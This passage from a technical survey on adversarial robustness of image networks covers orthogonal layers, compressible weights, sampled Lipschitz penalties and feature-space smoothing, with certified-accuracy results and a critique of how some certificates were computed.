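An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its singular values all equal 1 and the product of the layers' norms is 1 at any depth. A certified radius in feature space therefore also holds in input space. The bound is much tighter because an orthogonal matrix has no most-stretched direction that could fail to line up with the next layer's. ReLU can still shrink distances, so many networks with orthogonal layers use activations that preserve the size of small changes, such as taking the absolute value of some coordinates or sorting them in small groups.

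The penalty used in Parseval networks makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, while parameterisation makes them exactly orthogonal, up to rounding. For example, one can train an unconstrained matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the weights. In two dimensions, the resulting matrix is always a rotation, and training changes only its angle.

A third method optimises directly over orthogonal matrices. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) multiply each weight matrix by an approximate rotation at every step and reset its singular values to 1 once per epoch to remove the accumulated error. Their network replaces ordinary convolutions with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, which mixes neighbouring pixels and preserves lengths. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift,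 possibly with a change of sign.

The certified radii are useful only if training also widens the gaps between class scores, as with any known Lipschitz constant. One way to widen them is to subtract √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the loss stays high until the gap is large enough to certify a radius of ε.

The table gives certified accuracies in per cent from Hu and colleagues, with ℓ2 budgets. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions.

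| Dataset and network | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. A version trained for ε = 1 certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. The benefit of the extra size is less clear at ε = 36/255, where BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although its training set included generated images and LipNeXt's did not.

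These budgets are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each changes by only 0.65 of a level. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In an attention layer, the input determines the weights that multiply it, so there is no upper limit on how much the layer can stretch a perturbation.

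### Compression concentrates the singular values

Orthogonal layers have equal singular values, whereas low-rank compression works best when a few singular values dominate, because one can then drop the rest at little cost. Barsbey and colleagues find that this concentration makes networks easier to attack. Suppose the k largest of a matrix's h singular values account for all but a share s of their sum, and the smallest of those k is (1 − β) times the largest. Then

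σmax(W) ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

For 100 equal singular values, the bound is exact and σmax is 0.10 times the Frobenius norm. If ten equal values make up 90% of the sum and the other 90 share the rest equally, σmax rises to 0.32 times the Frobenius norm, and the bound rises to 0.90. The comparison requires a fixed Frobenius norm because shrinking all weights lowers σmax without making the matrix less compressible. A similar bound covers ℓ∞ attacks on networks in which a few neurons have much larger weights than the others.

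The experiments are better evidence that compressible networks are fragile than the bound is, because an upper bound can rise while the true value stays the same. On MNIST, the team trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, penalising the sum of the singular values while keeping the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations pointed more and more along the top singular directions. Robustness also fell with compressibility in larger convolutional networks and transformers.

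Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the relative effect of compressibility unchanged. The weakness also persisted when the team trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, in which one fixed change makes the network misclassify many images. Scaling up the weights alone made networks easier to attack but didn't make them more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

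Compressible networks can still be useful when a small model is necessary. After heavy pruning, a network trained to be compressible kept more of its accuracy, both on clean inputs and under attack, than an ordinary network pruned equally hard. Evening out the sizes of the dominant filters and setting the amount of pruning separately for each layer helped further. The team doubts that these measures can remove the problem entirely, and suggests combining moderate pruning with other methods, such as storing weights at lower precision.

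### Limiting the stretch by sampling

Khan and colleagues tried a cheaper way to limit L. For each training image x they draw one noisy copy x′ and add the penalty

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²)

to the classification loss, with a target of L = 0.032. They trained small convolutional networks with and without this penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They then froze each network and compared three classifiers, or heads, on its features: the linear layer from training, a linear support vector machine, and a prototype classifier with one prototype per class. This made six models per dataset. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the class.

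On MNIST, the prototype head on the Lipschitz-trained network kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.20. Accuracy had fallen to nearly zero for all three models without the penalty. The average length of a successful Carlini–Wagner perturbation rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head, and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two.

The other datasets gave weaker results. On CIFAR-10, the prototype head's Carlini–Wagner length was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, the support vector machine did best under projected gradient descent, and the penalty lowered the linear head's clean accuracy from 73.2% to 65.2%. The attacks used a single random start, so stronger attacks might lower all the robust accuracies.

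Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical rather than certified, because training checks the constraint only on sampled pairs. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated it. Increasing the penalty weight tenfold cut these shares to 4% and 40%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

Even with no violations, testing with random noise would reveal little about the worst direction. The average stretch on MNIST was 0.028, just below the target. For a linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features, the number this network has, the largest stretch is at least seven times the average over random directions. If this network behaved the same way, L would be at least 0.196, and dividing by 0.032 instead would make the radius at least six times too large.

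The team also reports that in its early experiments, the attack maximised the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty weakened the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were. This mistake is easy to repeat.

### Smoothing the features with noise

Smoothing gives a guarantee without any constraint on the network's weights. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, compute the features of each copy, scaled to length one, and average them. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy and the clean features, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For every perturbation of length up to ε, the smoothed features of the perturbed image have a cosine similarity to the clean features of at least

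2P(q(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where P is the standard normal distribution function and q is its inverse. The bound applies as long as q(S) exceeds ε/σ. With σ = 0.5, S = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is 0.56. The proof shows that q of the score changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, whatever the network, so the noise itself supplies a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

The same bound can certify top-1 retrieval, which returns the text whose features are most similar to the image's. Let a and b be the image's similarities to the best text and to a rival, and t the similarity between the two texts. Any unit vector equally similar to both texts has a similarity to the clean features of at most

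γ = √(1 − (a − b)²/(2(1 − t)))

The result can't change while the guaranteed similarity exceeds the largest γ over all rivals, so the certified radius is σ·(q(S) − q((1 + γ)/2)). For a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and t = 0, γ is 0.82, and the radius is 0.144 when S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5. For a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and t = 0.5, γ is 0.995, and a radius can be certified only if S exceeds 0.997.

The guarantee is exact only if S is known exactly, but S is estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. Xia and colleagues use a lower confidence bound for their baseline, ordinary randomized smoothing, but put the estimated score directly into the formula for their own method. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate of 0.95 has a lower bound of 0.931 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius in the first example from 0.144 to 0.065. A sharper inequality would usually reduce the radius less.

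The tests used pretrained image encoders with unchanged weights, adding a trained denoiser before each encoder and a correction module after it. With SigLIP 2, an encoder that places images and texts in the same feature space, certified accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes was 81.3% at ε = 0.5 and 64.0% at ε = 1, compared with 80.9% and 67.6% for ordinary randomized smoothing. The 64.0% presumably relies on scores measured after the trained classification head, because the encoder's own scores could certify at most 19.4% at ε = 1.

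Retrieval was much harder to certify. On the COCO collection of captioned photographs, SigLIP 2 found a correct caption for 67.7% of images. With σ = 0.125, the method certified 29.2% at ε = 0.25. Many captions resemble each other, so γ is often close to 1.

Certification takes 10,000 passes through the encoder per image, whereas a network with L = 1 needs only one. For everyday use in LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, the team averages only eight noisy copies, which raises the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. Averaging greatly improved accuracy under attack, but eight samples are too few for a useful certificate. The guarantee covers only ℓ2 perturbations and decisions based on cosine similarity, so it doesn't extend to the text that a model like LLaVA writes about an image.
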